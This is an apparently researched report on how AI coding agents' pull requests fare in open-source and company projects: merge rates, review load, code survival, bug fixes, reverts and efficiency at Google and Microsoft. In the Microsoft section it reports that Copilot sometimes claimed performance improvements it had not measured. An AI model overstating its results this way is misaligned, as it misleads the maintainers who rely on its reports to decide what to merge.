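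*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, by maintainer Andrew Lamb, describes how AI pull requests have affected Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and automatic tests sometimes took more than seven hours to start.

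*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) explains that Lamb used to feel he owed every contributor a review, because opening a pull request took substantial effort and showed commitment. Writing a short prompt for an agent takes little effort, so he can no longer infer much about contributors from their pull requests. DataFusion now limits people without write access to three open pull requests at a time and declines work from unsupervised agents. It also closes pull requests from prolific authors sooner if they leave questions unanswered or paste in an agent's reply.

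Lamb also says he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom instead of the cause, though he adds that human contributors often do the same. Several contributors sent separate patches for how DataFusion handles subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for a new query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design. A benchmark that graded each patch only on its own issue could have passed them all.

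Review can also make a poor submission good enough to merge. One pull request to DataFusion began with more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests. After several rounds of changes, the project merged a version with 191 changed lines that showed the new behavior much more clearly. This counts as a success in the merge rate, just as it would have if the project had merged the first version.

### Policies that block good and bad code alike

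A ban on AI contributions lowers the merge rate regardless of code quality. Of the 119 people who answered the Linux Foundation's question about policy, 10% said their project banned AI contributions outright, and 35% said it formally permitted them. Click and other projects have closed pull requests because of their bans on generative AI.

De Icaza ran into such a policy himself. His team had made 60 to 80 improvements to its own copy of the game engine Godot, and as a trial he submitted one small bug fix that the team had already tested in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. De Icaza sympathizes with the volunteers who have to review Godot's submissions, but argues that such rules punish honesty and encourage other people to hide their tools. The rules would also distort the data, because disclosed fixes count as failures for AI and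 undisclosed ones that get through may be credited to humans.

De Icaza treats contributors very differently at his own project, SwiftTerm, where he has seen AI patches improve a great deal in a year. He regards each pull request as evidence that a user has hit a real problem. Before reading a patch line by line, he runs AI reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI on it and passes their findings on to the contributor. If the contributor of an important fix disappears, he may finish the work and merge it himself. At DataFusion, an unanswered comment is now a reason to close a pull request from a prolific author. The same patch from the same agent could therefore be merged at SwiftTerm but closed at DataFusion. SwiftTerm probably receives far fewer submissions, and de Icaza accepts that his approach would be hard to extend to projects whose few maintainers are already overstretched.

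Some projects have stopped taking outside code altogether, as ezyang (2026) notes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every pull request from outside and turns it into a bug report or a discussion, so an outsider's agent has a merge rate of zero there even if it runs the same model as the maintainers' own. The drawing-software project tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. These policies don't have to mean that the maintainers distrust AI, since maintainers of such projects prefer to have their own agents write the code, according to MacManus (2026) in *PRs NOT Welcome*.

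Vercel, a web software company, has built a similar system for its AI SDK, a toolkit for adding AI to applications. The project had almost 800 open pull requests in late June. Four weeks after introducing the system, Vercel said that its agents wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged. Vercel engineer Lars Grammel said the team learns to trust a particular agent with a particular prompt once it has a record of fixing a certain kind of bug. An outsider's agent has no such record, so its work takes longer to check. The figures are Vercel's own and don't show how many of the agents' attempts failed.

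### Why scarce review time weakens the merge rate as a measure

For some contributions, the coding-tool company Kilo now finds it easier to generate a pull request again from scratch than to review the one it received, according to Kilo's *Code Is Cheap. Review Is Expensive*. When writing code was the slow part, a project could hope to look at most of what arrived, and its merge rate said something about the quality of the submissions. Once more arrives than anyone can read, the merge rate also depends on the length of the queue:

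merge rate = share reviewed × share of reviewed work accepted

The merge rate can fall even as agents improve and a project merges more of their work, if pull requests arrive faster than maintainers can review them. Suppose a project's maintainers can review 100 pull requests a month. At first 100 arrive and 60 are good enough, so the merge rate is 60%. A year later, 80% of the agents' work is good enough, but 300 pull requests arrive. The maintainers still review 100 and merge 80, so the merge rate falls to 27%.

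In practice, maintainers look for signs of which pull requests deserve their time, such as who sent them and whether that person has contributed before, whereas the example assumes they choose at random. This makes good use of limited time, but it means an author's reputation can decide whether anyone reads the code.

Data from 294 widely used projects are consistent with this explanation. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports that pull requests rose after 2025 while merge rates fell, with the sharpest effect among one-time contributors. A decline in average submission quality would produce the same pattern, and both explanations may be true. Neither would mean that the agents had become worse, since people who could not have written a patch before can now send one.

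The merge rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents. DataFusion's limit of three open pull requests pushes contributors to choose their most important work, which should raise the share that gets merged. AI reviewers like de Icaza's could shorten the queue. But Lamb warns that maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests only because a coding agent has approved them, and says this is lowering the quality of the code. He now reviews approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes where needed.

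## What happens to AI-written code in open-source projects after it is merged?

If maintainers approve code without reading it closely, its faults will show up later, when somebody has to repair or remove it. Studies so far do not show open-source projects discarding agents' code soon after merging it. Projects seem to modify agents' lines about as often as lines written by humans, or perhaps a little less often. One large study found that agents' lines needed more bug fixes, but the difference was small in absolute terms and another team could not confirm it. Most of the studies cover code that agents wrote before August 2025.

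### How researchers follow a line of code

A study of code survival takes the lines that a pull request adds and looks for the first later commit that changes or deletes each one. Git, which stores a project's history, has a command called *blame* that lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. Lines can move without changing. If someone adds ten lines at the top of a file, the text on line 40 moves to line 50. A researcher who looks only at line 40 will find different text there and may conclude that someone modified the original line.

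Tracking changes by line number can ruin a result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared three tracking methods with 299 lines whose history one author had read by hand. (This team is not the Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran who compared merge rates.) Only 36% of the modifications reported by line-number tracking were real. When tracking followed each line through moves and renamed files, 99% of the reported modifications were real, though it missed about 7% of the real ones. The check left out files with long histories, where every method probably does worse.

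A *survival curve* shows the share of lines that nobody has modified after a given number of days. Some lines are still unmodified when a study ends, and some of those are only a few months old. Researchers call these lines *censored*, because nobody knows how much longer they will last. The usual method, named after Kaplan and Meier, counts each line only for as long as the researchers could watch it:

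S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of unmodified lines under observation at each step, and d is the number that developers modify at that step. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 lines and developers modify 50 in the first month. The researchers then stop following another 350 lines because their pull requests were recent. Developers modify 60 of the remaining 600 in the second month. Two-month survival is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Dividing the 110 modified lines by 1,000 gives 11% modified and so 89% survival, which is too high because nobody observed 350 of the lines during the second month.

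A *hazard ratio* summarizes the difference between two curves in one number. If developers modify 1 in 1,000 still-unmodified human-written lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they modify 0.8 in 1,000 still-unmodified agent-written lines. At those rates, they would modify 13.9% of the human-written lines and 11.3% of the agent-written lines over 150 days. A ratio above 1 means developers modify agent-written lines sooner, and a 95% interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

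The ratio is an average over the whole period, so it can hide a reversal. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers had modified 10% of human-written lines and 11% to 12% of agent-written lines after 30 days. The order reversed after 45 to 60 days, and by the end of 2025 developers had modified 25% of the human-written lines and 20% to 22% of the agent-written ones. These differences are within the margin of error, but they show how a three-week study and a five-month study could get opposite results and both be correct.

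Modified lines are not necessarily defective, since developers also change good code to add features, rename things or tidy the layout. In the lingo.dev project, one commit changed 128 lines that Devin had written just to make them follow the project's style rules, and all 128 count as modified. Across the dataset, 19% of the changes to a line's content altered only whitespace.

### Three studies with different answers

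In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) tested the idea that AI-written code is disposable, merged quickly and soon replaced. The January version of their study followed about 210,000 lines of code in 201 projects from AIDev, the dataset behind most research on merge rates. By the end of 2025, developers had modified 53.9% of the ag
ents' lines and 69.3% of the human-written ones. The hazard ratio was 0.84, which means that the agents' lines were modified at a rate about 16% lower at any given time. Devin's lines were modified more often than the human-written ones, at 71.7%, while the rates for the other four agents were between 39% and 49%.

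All of these percentages are probably far too high, because the January version tracked lines by line number. Rahman and colleagues tracked one set of human-written lines both by number and by identity. The share that developers appeared to have modified was 64.5% by number and 29.0% by identity.

Rahman and Shihab have since revised their study. The new version tracks lines of code through Git history, compares agents' code only with human code in the same repository and gives every pull request equal weight. The hazard ratio is almost the same as before, at 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), but the advantage is absent in the first two weeks and builds up later. For Devin alone, the ratio is 0.95, with an interval that includes 1.

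According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Popescu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They checked whether the lines added in each pull request's first commit were still unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits from any of the five agents studied, though the differences were small. The short window may explain part of this result, since agents' lines also did slightly worse than human lines in the first month of the AIDev data.

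The third study follows code for longer and covers more recent agents. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified agents' commits by names, email addresses and signatures. They found no clear difference in how soon developers modified agent-written and human-written code (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45).

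A larger share of agents' lines than human lines survived (75.8% versus 65.6%), even though the hazard ratio is above 1. One reason is that the agents' lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them. The raw percentages also mix quiet projects with busy ones, whereas the hazard ratio compares lines only within the same repository.

Xia and Miller also found that the difference between agents and humans varied widely from project to project. Among the extreme cases in the AIDev data, developers in the project weave modified 17% of 332 agent-written lines and 93% of 296 human-written lines, while those in mini-qr modified 73% of 30 agent-written lines and 1% of 1,068 human-written lines. An average across such projects is therefore a poor guide to the result in any one of them.

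### How measurement choices change the result

The three studies used different data and different methods, so it was unclear which of these caused the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the method. They started from the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and identified nine choices that every such study has to make. Six of the choices affect the hazard ratio directly:

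| Choice | Options | Hazard ratio, four "supervised" agents | Hazard ratio, Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line (in a sample of lines) | By number / by identity | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 1.29 |
| Third-party and machine-generated files | Keep / remove | 0.38 / 0.89 | 0.39 / 0.90 |
| What counts once | Each line / each pull request / each block of lines | 0.89 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 1.19 / 1.56 |
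| What counts as a modification | Any change / only a change in the code's structure | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Which code to compare | All repositories together / only within each repository | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 1.06 |
| Minimum time under observation | Five months / eight months | – | 0.90 / 1.70 |

The other three choices are how to calculate the margin of error, decide why someone changed a line, and identify who changed it. Almost none of the pull requests from the "supervised" agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) were old enough for the eight-month test.

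For the supervised agents, every ratio in the table is below 1. For Devin, whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends on the method, largely because of a single pull request to pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, 42% of all the Devin lines in the dataset, and developers modified only 5% of them. When each line counts once, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable, and excluding it raises the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. The eight-month minimum also excludes it, which is why that row changes so much.

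The second row has a similar explanation. Nearly all the lines in third-party and generated files came from human pull requests, and most of those lines were in one bundled file. Projects replace such files as a whole, so including them raised the share of human lines counted as modified from 25.0% to 46.5%.

Combining the first five choices in every way the data allowed gave 88 *specifications*, or complete ways of doing the analysis. Half of them concern Devin, and 22 of those compare its code with human code across all repositories. The number that show developers modifying Devin's code sooner depends mainly on how the researchers calculate the margin of error:

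| Margin of error | Devin's code lasts longer | No clear difference | Developers modify Devin's code sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every line as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose a project deletes a folder that contains 5,000 of Devin's lines. A method that treats lines as independent counts this one decision as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code does not last. *Clustering* by repository treats the lines in a project as a group that tends to change together, and bases the margin of error on how much the results vary between projects. Clustering does not change the hazard ratio, but for Devin's lines it widened the 95% interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

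Clustering by repository is the better method because lines in the same project change together. The January version of *Will It Survive?* probably didn't cluster this way either, since its interval of 0.83 to 0.85 is far too narrow for 201 projects that differ so much.

Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels that marked each pull request as human or AI, and repeated the analysis 500 times. The shuffled data often produced three or more results against Devin, so the three in the real data are weak evidence. When they compared code only within repositories, they found no difference in any of the 22 specifications. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's and human code, so they could have detected a difference only if developers modified Devin's lines at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

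The result for the supervised agents is stronger. Their code lasted longer than human code in 13 of the 22 specifications across repositories and 11 of the 22 within them, with clustering by repository. Shuffling the labels rarely produced that many. Only one specification clearly favored human code, and it tracked lines by number, which is unreliable. Most of the advantage came from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 within repositories (0.46 to 0.95). Code from each of the other three agents did not clearly differ from human code.

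AIDev does not record how closely anyone watched an agent, so its data can't establish supervision as the cause of this. Copilot also usually opens pull requests from its own account, much as Devin does. Selection could be a cause too, since Copilot had the lowest merge rate of the five agents and maintainers may have kept only its better work.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. Projects merged most of the supervised agents' code in June and July 2025, later than most of the human code. When Rahman and Shihab compared only code merged by the same repository in the same month, the ratio rose to 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so this comparison does not refute the finding, but it makes the finding less secure than the number of specifications suggests.

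### Do agents' lines need more bug fixes?

AI-written and human-written code can be modified at similar overall rates but for different reasons. Xia and Miller sorted the later commits by purpose and looked separately at *corrective* ones, which fix bugs or security flaws or undo earlier changes. For these commits, the hazard ratio for agents' lines compared with human lines was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

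This is the best evidence that agents' code has more defects after it is merged. The study compared code within repositories, clustered its standard errors and controlled for file type. But the lower end of the interval is close to 1, and the result depends on correctly identifying which commits are fixes.

Xia and Miller classified commits mostly with rules about file types and the words in commit messages, and used a language model for unclear cases. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand and agreed with the classifier almost perfectly. Such rules can still misclassify commits. The message of the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines begins with "fix:", so a simple keyword rule labels it a bug fix, though two of three language models correctly labelled it as something else.

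Rahman and colleagues found that the choice of classifier reversed the direction of the result on the AIDev data. The corrective hazard ratio for all agents together was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37, fairly close to Xia and Miller's figure, with language models' labels. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. The keyword rules agreed with human labels much less well than Xia and Miller's classifier had, so the test does not show that Xia and Miller's labels were wrong. The language models' labels are more trustworthy, and the result they give is in the same direction as the original finding but does not confirm it.

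A second measure from the same data shows no difference. After correcting for the language models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that modified code were bug fixes, whether the code came from supervised agents, Devin or humans. This estimate is based on commits, while the hazard ratio is based on lines and accounts for when each change happened.

Weak review may increase how often agents' code is modified relative to human code. Xia and Miller found that in projects where the share of pull requests merged without a review was ten percentage points higher, the hazard ratio for modification of agents' lines relative to human lines was about 6% higher. This counts all modifications, not only bug fixes. The six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

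When agents' share of a project's code rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were also about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by humans alone, so agents were not doing all of the extra corrective work. The study cannot rule out that fast-growing projects both use more agents and discover more bugs, which could explain the link.

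The evidence on who repairs agents' code is mixed. People made 88% of the commits that modified agents' code in Rahman and colleagues' data, which end in December 2025. In Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to lines that agents had written. Xia and Miller sampled only projects that used agents regularly, which may explain some of the difference. People may also have started to give agents more of the maintenance.

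### How often projects revert agents' pull requests

A revert is better evidence of failure than a modified line, because somebody decided to undo the change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed about 26,000 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from Codex, 10.5% from Claude Code, 11.4% from Cursor, 12.5% from Copilot and 14.5% from Devin, compared with 11.5% from humans. Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate.

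These rates are rough. Kraishan searched later commits to the file each pull request had changed most, looking for messages that resembled reverts. The paper describes no check that the revert undid that pull request, so several sound contributions to a frequently changed file could be counted as failures. The method also misses code that was removed without a message calling it a revert.

The comparison with humans is also weakened by where the code came from. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories that agents also used, but most of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories. Codex's low rate may therefore partly reflect the projects that used it. Xia and Miller compared code within repositories and estimated a hazard ratio of 1.42 for reverts, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so the revert rate for agents' code could be much lower or much higher than the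 human rate.

Even rough rates help estimate the last term of the formula for useful code, the chance that accepted code lasts. If lasting means only that nobody reverts the change within 90 days, this chance is 86% to 94% for agents and 89% for humans, based on Kraishan's figures. In METR's blind reviews, maintainers approved 39% of agents' passing patches and 68% of human ones. The two studies cover different work, but together they suggest that agents' disadvantage is much larger at review than in later reverts. One reason may be that review removes much of the worst code.

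### Warnings and failures

Some studies look for faults in the code directly, using *static analysis* tools, which read code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble. Many of these patterns are *code smells*, such as a very complicated function or code copied into several places, which make code harder to maintain but don't stop it from working.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples that show the difference between a warning and a failure. In hysteria2, Copilot wrote code that passed a command to the operating system in a way that can let an attacker run other commands if the command includes text from a user. Here the command was fixed text, so the line shown was a risky habit rather than an exploitable vulnerability. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program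 crashed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition about three weeks later.

Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on code before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories. They found 484,366 new issues, of which 89.3% were code smells. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. Developers may not have fixed the rest, since a warning also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the code around it.

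In a smaller study, *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) analysed 1,210 bug-fixing pull requests that agents wrote and Python projects merged. The analysis program flagged new issues in 190 of them, or 16%. Of the 1,190 issues, 1,059 were code smells, 83 were places to check for security problems, and 48 were probable bugs. One pull request by Cursor accounted for 233 of the issues. After adjusting for the number of changed lines, the researchers found no significant differences between agents.

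The 48 probable bugs are few but mostly serious. In 23 cases, the code called a function with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crashes a Python program when it reaches the call. Running the affected code once would expose most of these mistakes, so either the projects' tests did not cover those lines or the warnings were false. Cynthia and colleagues did not run the code to check which.

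Both studies analysed only AI-written changes, so they cannot show whether humans would have caused fewer warnings. The studies that include a human comparison have conflicting results. Xia and Miller found that agents introduced 14% more security warnings per changed line than humans, and 51% more of the most severe kind. They also found 10% more warnings about known flaws in the outside packages a project uses.

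Kraishan, by contrast, found security warnings in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Kraishan used a simpler search for eight kinds of suspicious text and did not adjust for differences between repositories, so Xia and Miller's result is more reliable. Claude Code had the highest rate in Kraishan's study, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, which gave it many more chances to trigger a warning. Neither study checked whether anyone could exploit the flagged code.

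Agents' merged code contains real bugs, and it probably needs somewhat more bug fixes than human code in the same project. The size of the difference is uncertain, and nobody has shown that it holds for the agents of late 2026. The large totals of warnings add little evidence about bugs, because about nine in ten warnings concern maintainability and most of the rest are unconfirmed.

### Faults that line survival misses

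The librealsense crash shows that tracking whether lines survive can miss bugs. The line that crashed used a constant that did not exist, and the maintainer fixed it by adding a definition elsewhere in the file, leaving Copilot's line unchanged. A survival study would count that line as one that lasted, although it had broken the program for three weeks. Such a study would also miss bugs where an agent leaves something out, such as a check for invalid input, and the fix only adds lines.

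An agent's change can also break code that a human wrote. If a developer then fixes the human's code, the study counts a modification to a human line and none to the agent's, which makes the agent look better and the human look worse.

Other faults stay in place because nobody has noticed them. For example, Codex tried to speed up wavesurfer.js, but its change left the program as slow as before. A security hole can also remain for years until someone looks for it. Rahman and Shihab add that developers tend not to edit code they did not write. If nobody on a project feels responsible for an agent's code, that alone may make it last longer.

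An agent may write its own version of a function that the project already has, and both versions may work and remain in the codebase. This duplication causes problems later, when a developer fixes a bug in one version without knowing about the other. Static analysis can find some of these duplicates, but the extra copy still counts as a success in survival data.

Line counts also don't measure how serious a fault was. Fixing a misspelled label and fixing an error that deleted users' files may each change one line, so they count equally in a survival study. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many people each fault affected and how long it lasted, which code repositories seldom record. Companies that run their own software often keep such records.

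## What do companies' own records show about AI-written code in production?

In Google's records of its own C++ code, AI-written changes fail more builds than human ones and take up more of reviewers' time, but developers revert them slightly less often. The functions that AI mostly wrote have also come to use more computing resources, compared with those that people mostly wrote. Microsoft's records for one large project likewise show more review and few reverts. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither compared AI and people on the same tasks.

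### How Google records who wrote the code

Researchers who study open-source code have to infer authorship from branch names, signatures and accounts, which miss much of the agents' work. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses better records, from a company whose programming tools log each changed byte of code, roughly one character, as AI-generated or human while the developer is working. The researchers don't name the company because they wrote the paper for anonymous review, but all eight work at Google. They followed the logged bytes into the submitted change, the final merged version and the functions running in production.

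This method identifies AI-written code that carries no signature, and it can split authorship when a person and a model wrote code together. If AI wrote 70% of a line that triggers a warning, 0.7 is added to the AI count and 0.3 to the human count. Someone guessing afterwards would have to assign the whole line, and often the whole commit, to one author. Programs that try to recognize AI-written code from the text alone work poorly on code from unfamiliar models. One limit of the log is that a developer who retypes an AI's suggestion presumably counts as the author.

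The study covers 3.52 million changes in many programming languages, submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, AI's share of the code with known authorship rose from 29% to 69%. The quality comparisons cover only C++, where AI's share rose from 29% to 63%.

In this study, "AI-generated" covers code from coding agents and chat assistants, as well as the short completions that an editor offers while someone types. The study doesn't report results for agents separately.

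### More review, fewer reverts

The table shows how AI-written C++ changes compared with human-written ones. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common, or took longer, for AI-written changes:

| Outcome | Ratio of AI to human |
|---|---|
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Errors found by sanitizers | about 1.3 |
| Review threads that block merging until resolved | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
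| Rounds of review | 1.24 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Attempts to submit | 1.07 |
| Reverts | about 0.9 |

*Sanitizers* are tools that watch a program while it runs and report faults such as misuse of memory.

Tran and colleagues also tracked the share of an application's processor time and memory that individual functions used in production. By early 2026, the processor share had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level for functions written mostly by AI and 1.25 times for those written mostly by people, so the AI figure was about 5% higher. For memory, the figures were nearly 1.36 and 1.25, a difference of about 8%.

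The paper's summary describes this as a 5–8% increase in the use of computing resources. The study found that one group of functions grew faster than another, and that most of the growth happened in both groups. It did not find that an AI-written function uses 5% more processor time than a human-written one that does the same job.

### Why AI-written code may cost more to run

AI-written code contained about twice as many loops as human-written code and made fewer calls to the standard library, which provides ready-made functions for common jobs. The reduction in calls was 30–40% according to the paper's text, but the ratio of 0.4 in its table would mean 60%. Google's shared libraries are carefully optimized, so a loop that an AI writes from scratch may well do the same work more slowly.

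AI-written code also copied data unnecessarily more often. In C++, a program that adds an item to a list can either copy the item or *move* it, which means handing over the memory that the item already occupies:

```cpp
results.push_back(row);             // makes a second copy of row
results.push_back(std::move(row));  // hands over row's memory
```

If the program never needs `row` again, copying it gives the same result as moving it but can take more time and memory. Both versions pass ordinary tests, and the needless copy looks normal to a reviewer. Warnings about copying and memory allocation were 39% more common in AI-written code, and about half of them were about a missing move like this one.

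Measurements from running programs fit this explanation. Over the year, the share of processor time spent in Google's shared libraries fell by 2.3 percentage points for the AI group and 1.3 points for the human group. But Tran and colleagues don't estimate how much of the extra growth in costs came from loops or copying, so the link between code style and cost is plausible but unproven.

Warnings about correctness and safety were 6% less common in AI-written code. Warnings about "interface and coupling burden" were 15% more common, but this is weak evidence of bad design because 99% of them came from two rules about header files, one of which says that code should list exactly the files it uses. Fixing them is usually simple.

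### Does review catch the serious faults?

Tran and colleagues conclude that automatic checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors in AI-written code, so its main drawback is the extra maintenance and computing it requires later. The low revert rate supports the claim about fatal errors. To test the claim about later problems, they checked whether inefficient code was less likely to survive a longer review or more rounds of review. They found no clear relationship, so reviewers apparently don't notice the inefficiency even when they spend longer on the code.

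The study has no comparison with code that skipped review, so it can't show that review keeps reverts low. Developers had discarded much of what the AI tools generated before submitting anything. They may also have used AI for safer work. New code made up 83% of the typical AI-written change and 60% of the typical human one, and new code is often less likely to break something other people depend on.

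The AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human-written ones, a ratio of 2.7. The paper calls its review and reliability ratios unadjusted, although its methods section describes grouping changes by size. If the ratios are unadjusted and reviewers commented equally often on every line, AI-written changes should have attracted roughly 2.7 times as many comments. They attracted only 1.39 times as many, so their size alone could explain the extra review. Larger changes also have more chances to go wrong, which makes the low revert rate a little more impressive.

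A revert rate also misses faults that developers fix with a new change. Xia and Miller counted later bug fixes in open-source projects, but Google's study did not, so its evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that AI-written changes rarely fail badly enough for someone to undo them.

The finding about running costs has a similar weakness. The main comparison matched about 6,000 functions from each group by how much developers had edited them, but not by what the edits were for. If developers used AI more on functions that were gaining features or users, those functions would have become more expensive to run no matter who wrote the code.

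The study also can't show whether newer models write more efficient code. Google's tools used several generations of models during the year, and the data don't identify which model wrote which code, so most of the inefficient code could have come from older models. The data end in April 2026, before the release of today's leading models.

Google sells AI tools, so it has an interest in the results, and outsiders can't check them because the data are private. That is a reason to be more cautious about the favorable findings, such as the low revert rate, than about the higher computing costs, which Google would have little reason to invent.

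### Can better instructions fix the problem?

Tran and colleagues tested this on 50 C++ functions that each had at least one inefficiency warning. They deleted the body of each function and asked an agent to rewrite it with the same inputs, outputs and purpose. One prompt gave only the task, another added general feedback, and a third named the specific inefficiencies to avoid. The agent ran each prompt three times on every function.

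| Version | Warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.28 | – |
| Task only | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| General feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Specific feedback | 1.12 | 0.385 |

A rewritten function scores 1 if it is more efficient than the original, 0.5 if it is about the same and 0 if it is less so. The score weights the number of processor instructions twice as heavily as memory use.

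Specific feedback reduced the warnings by 11% and raised the efficiency score by 31%, so at least some of the problem can be corrected without a better model. But even with the best prompt, the average score was 0.385. A score below 0.5 means the rewritten functions were worse than the originals more often than they were better. The researchers argue that the faults mostly come from default settings and missing context, and that the preference for loops vanishes with enough guidance. The experiment doesn't show that much, because most of the warnings remained and the reported results cover warnings and efficiency, not loops.

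### Microsoft's record with Copilot

Microsoft's record covers one agent in a public project, so outsiders can check much of it. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers used Copilot on the core of .NET, the company's platform for building software. The project has about 14 million lines of text, and a bug in it can affect millions of developers. Copilot opened 878 pull requests between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, each at the request of someone with maintainer rights.

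| Author | Merged | Closed | Open | Merge rate without open pull requests | Merge rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| Outside contributors | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| Automation bots | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% | 82.2% |
| Copilot | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% | 60.9% |

Excluding open pull requests, Copilot's merge rate was 19 percentage points lower than that of Microsoft's staff. Across this project and six others run by the .NET team, Copilot's rate was 68.6%, ranging from 64.8% to 79.7%.

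The merge rate for Copilot's pull requests in dotnet/runtime started at 41.7% in May 2025, stayed between 59% and 70% from June to November, and has been around 71% since December, though the March figure is preliminary. At first, a firewall stopped Copilot from downloading the packages it needed to build the project, and nobody had given it instructions on how to build it, so it was submitting code it couldn't compile or test. Maintainers merged 38% of the pull requests opened before the team began to fix these problems and 69% of those opened afterwards.

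Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. The early jump is good evidence that setup matters, although the 38% is apparently based on only 21 pull requests. The slower rise since then is harder to explain, because the models, the instructions and the team's choice of tasks were all changing at once.

Merge rates varied widely by type of task. Microsoft's maintainers merged 85% of Copilot's cleanup work, 76% of its tests, 69% of its bug fixes, 65% of its new features and 55% of its performance improvements. Performance work also had the lowest merge rate in the open-source data. Copilot could write a complicated optimization when someone told it exactly what to do, but it was poor at judging whether a change made the program faster, and it sometimes claimed improvements it had not measured.

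In 56 of the unmerged pull requests, Copilot had changed no lines, either because the developer had changed their mind or because the issue needed no fix. These are weak evidence of the quality of Copilot's code, and excluding them raises the merge rate to 73%. Toub also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 253 closed pull requests by why they were closed. It classified 112 as drafts that closed automatically or that someone abandoned, and attributed 83 to problems with the work, such as a wrong approach or a better solution from someone else.

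Microsoft calculates from these figures that only 13% of the pull requests failed because of Copilot's output, excluding the abandoned drafts and a few other cases. This assumes the drafts would have been fine if somebody had reviewed them. If all the drafts were bad, about 25% of the pull requests that were no longer open would have failed for this reason, compared with about 11% if none were bad.

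Copilot also received help that the merge rate doesn't measure. Developers added their own commits to 52% of its merged pull requests, whereas 10% of merged human pull requests contained commits from anyone but the author. Maintainers merged 158 of Copilot's pull requests, about 20% of those they decided on, without any new commits after the first human comment. The median merged Copilot pull request had ten comments, compared with seven for the median human one. This 43% difference is close to Google's 39%, although Microsoft's count includes replies by Copilot and messages from bots.

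During a flight in January 2026, Toub used a phone to start nine Copilot pull requests. Maintainers eventually merged seven. Toub estimates that the nine created five to nine hours of review work for the team.

Developers later reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). Three reverts are too few to show a difference, since Copilot's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a small fraction of the rate for other pull requests to about twice as high. Both rates are far below the 12.5% that Kraishan found for Copilot in open-source projects, but Microsoft's search was much narrower. Microsoft counted only merged pull requests that had "revert" in the title and referred to an earlier pull request, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

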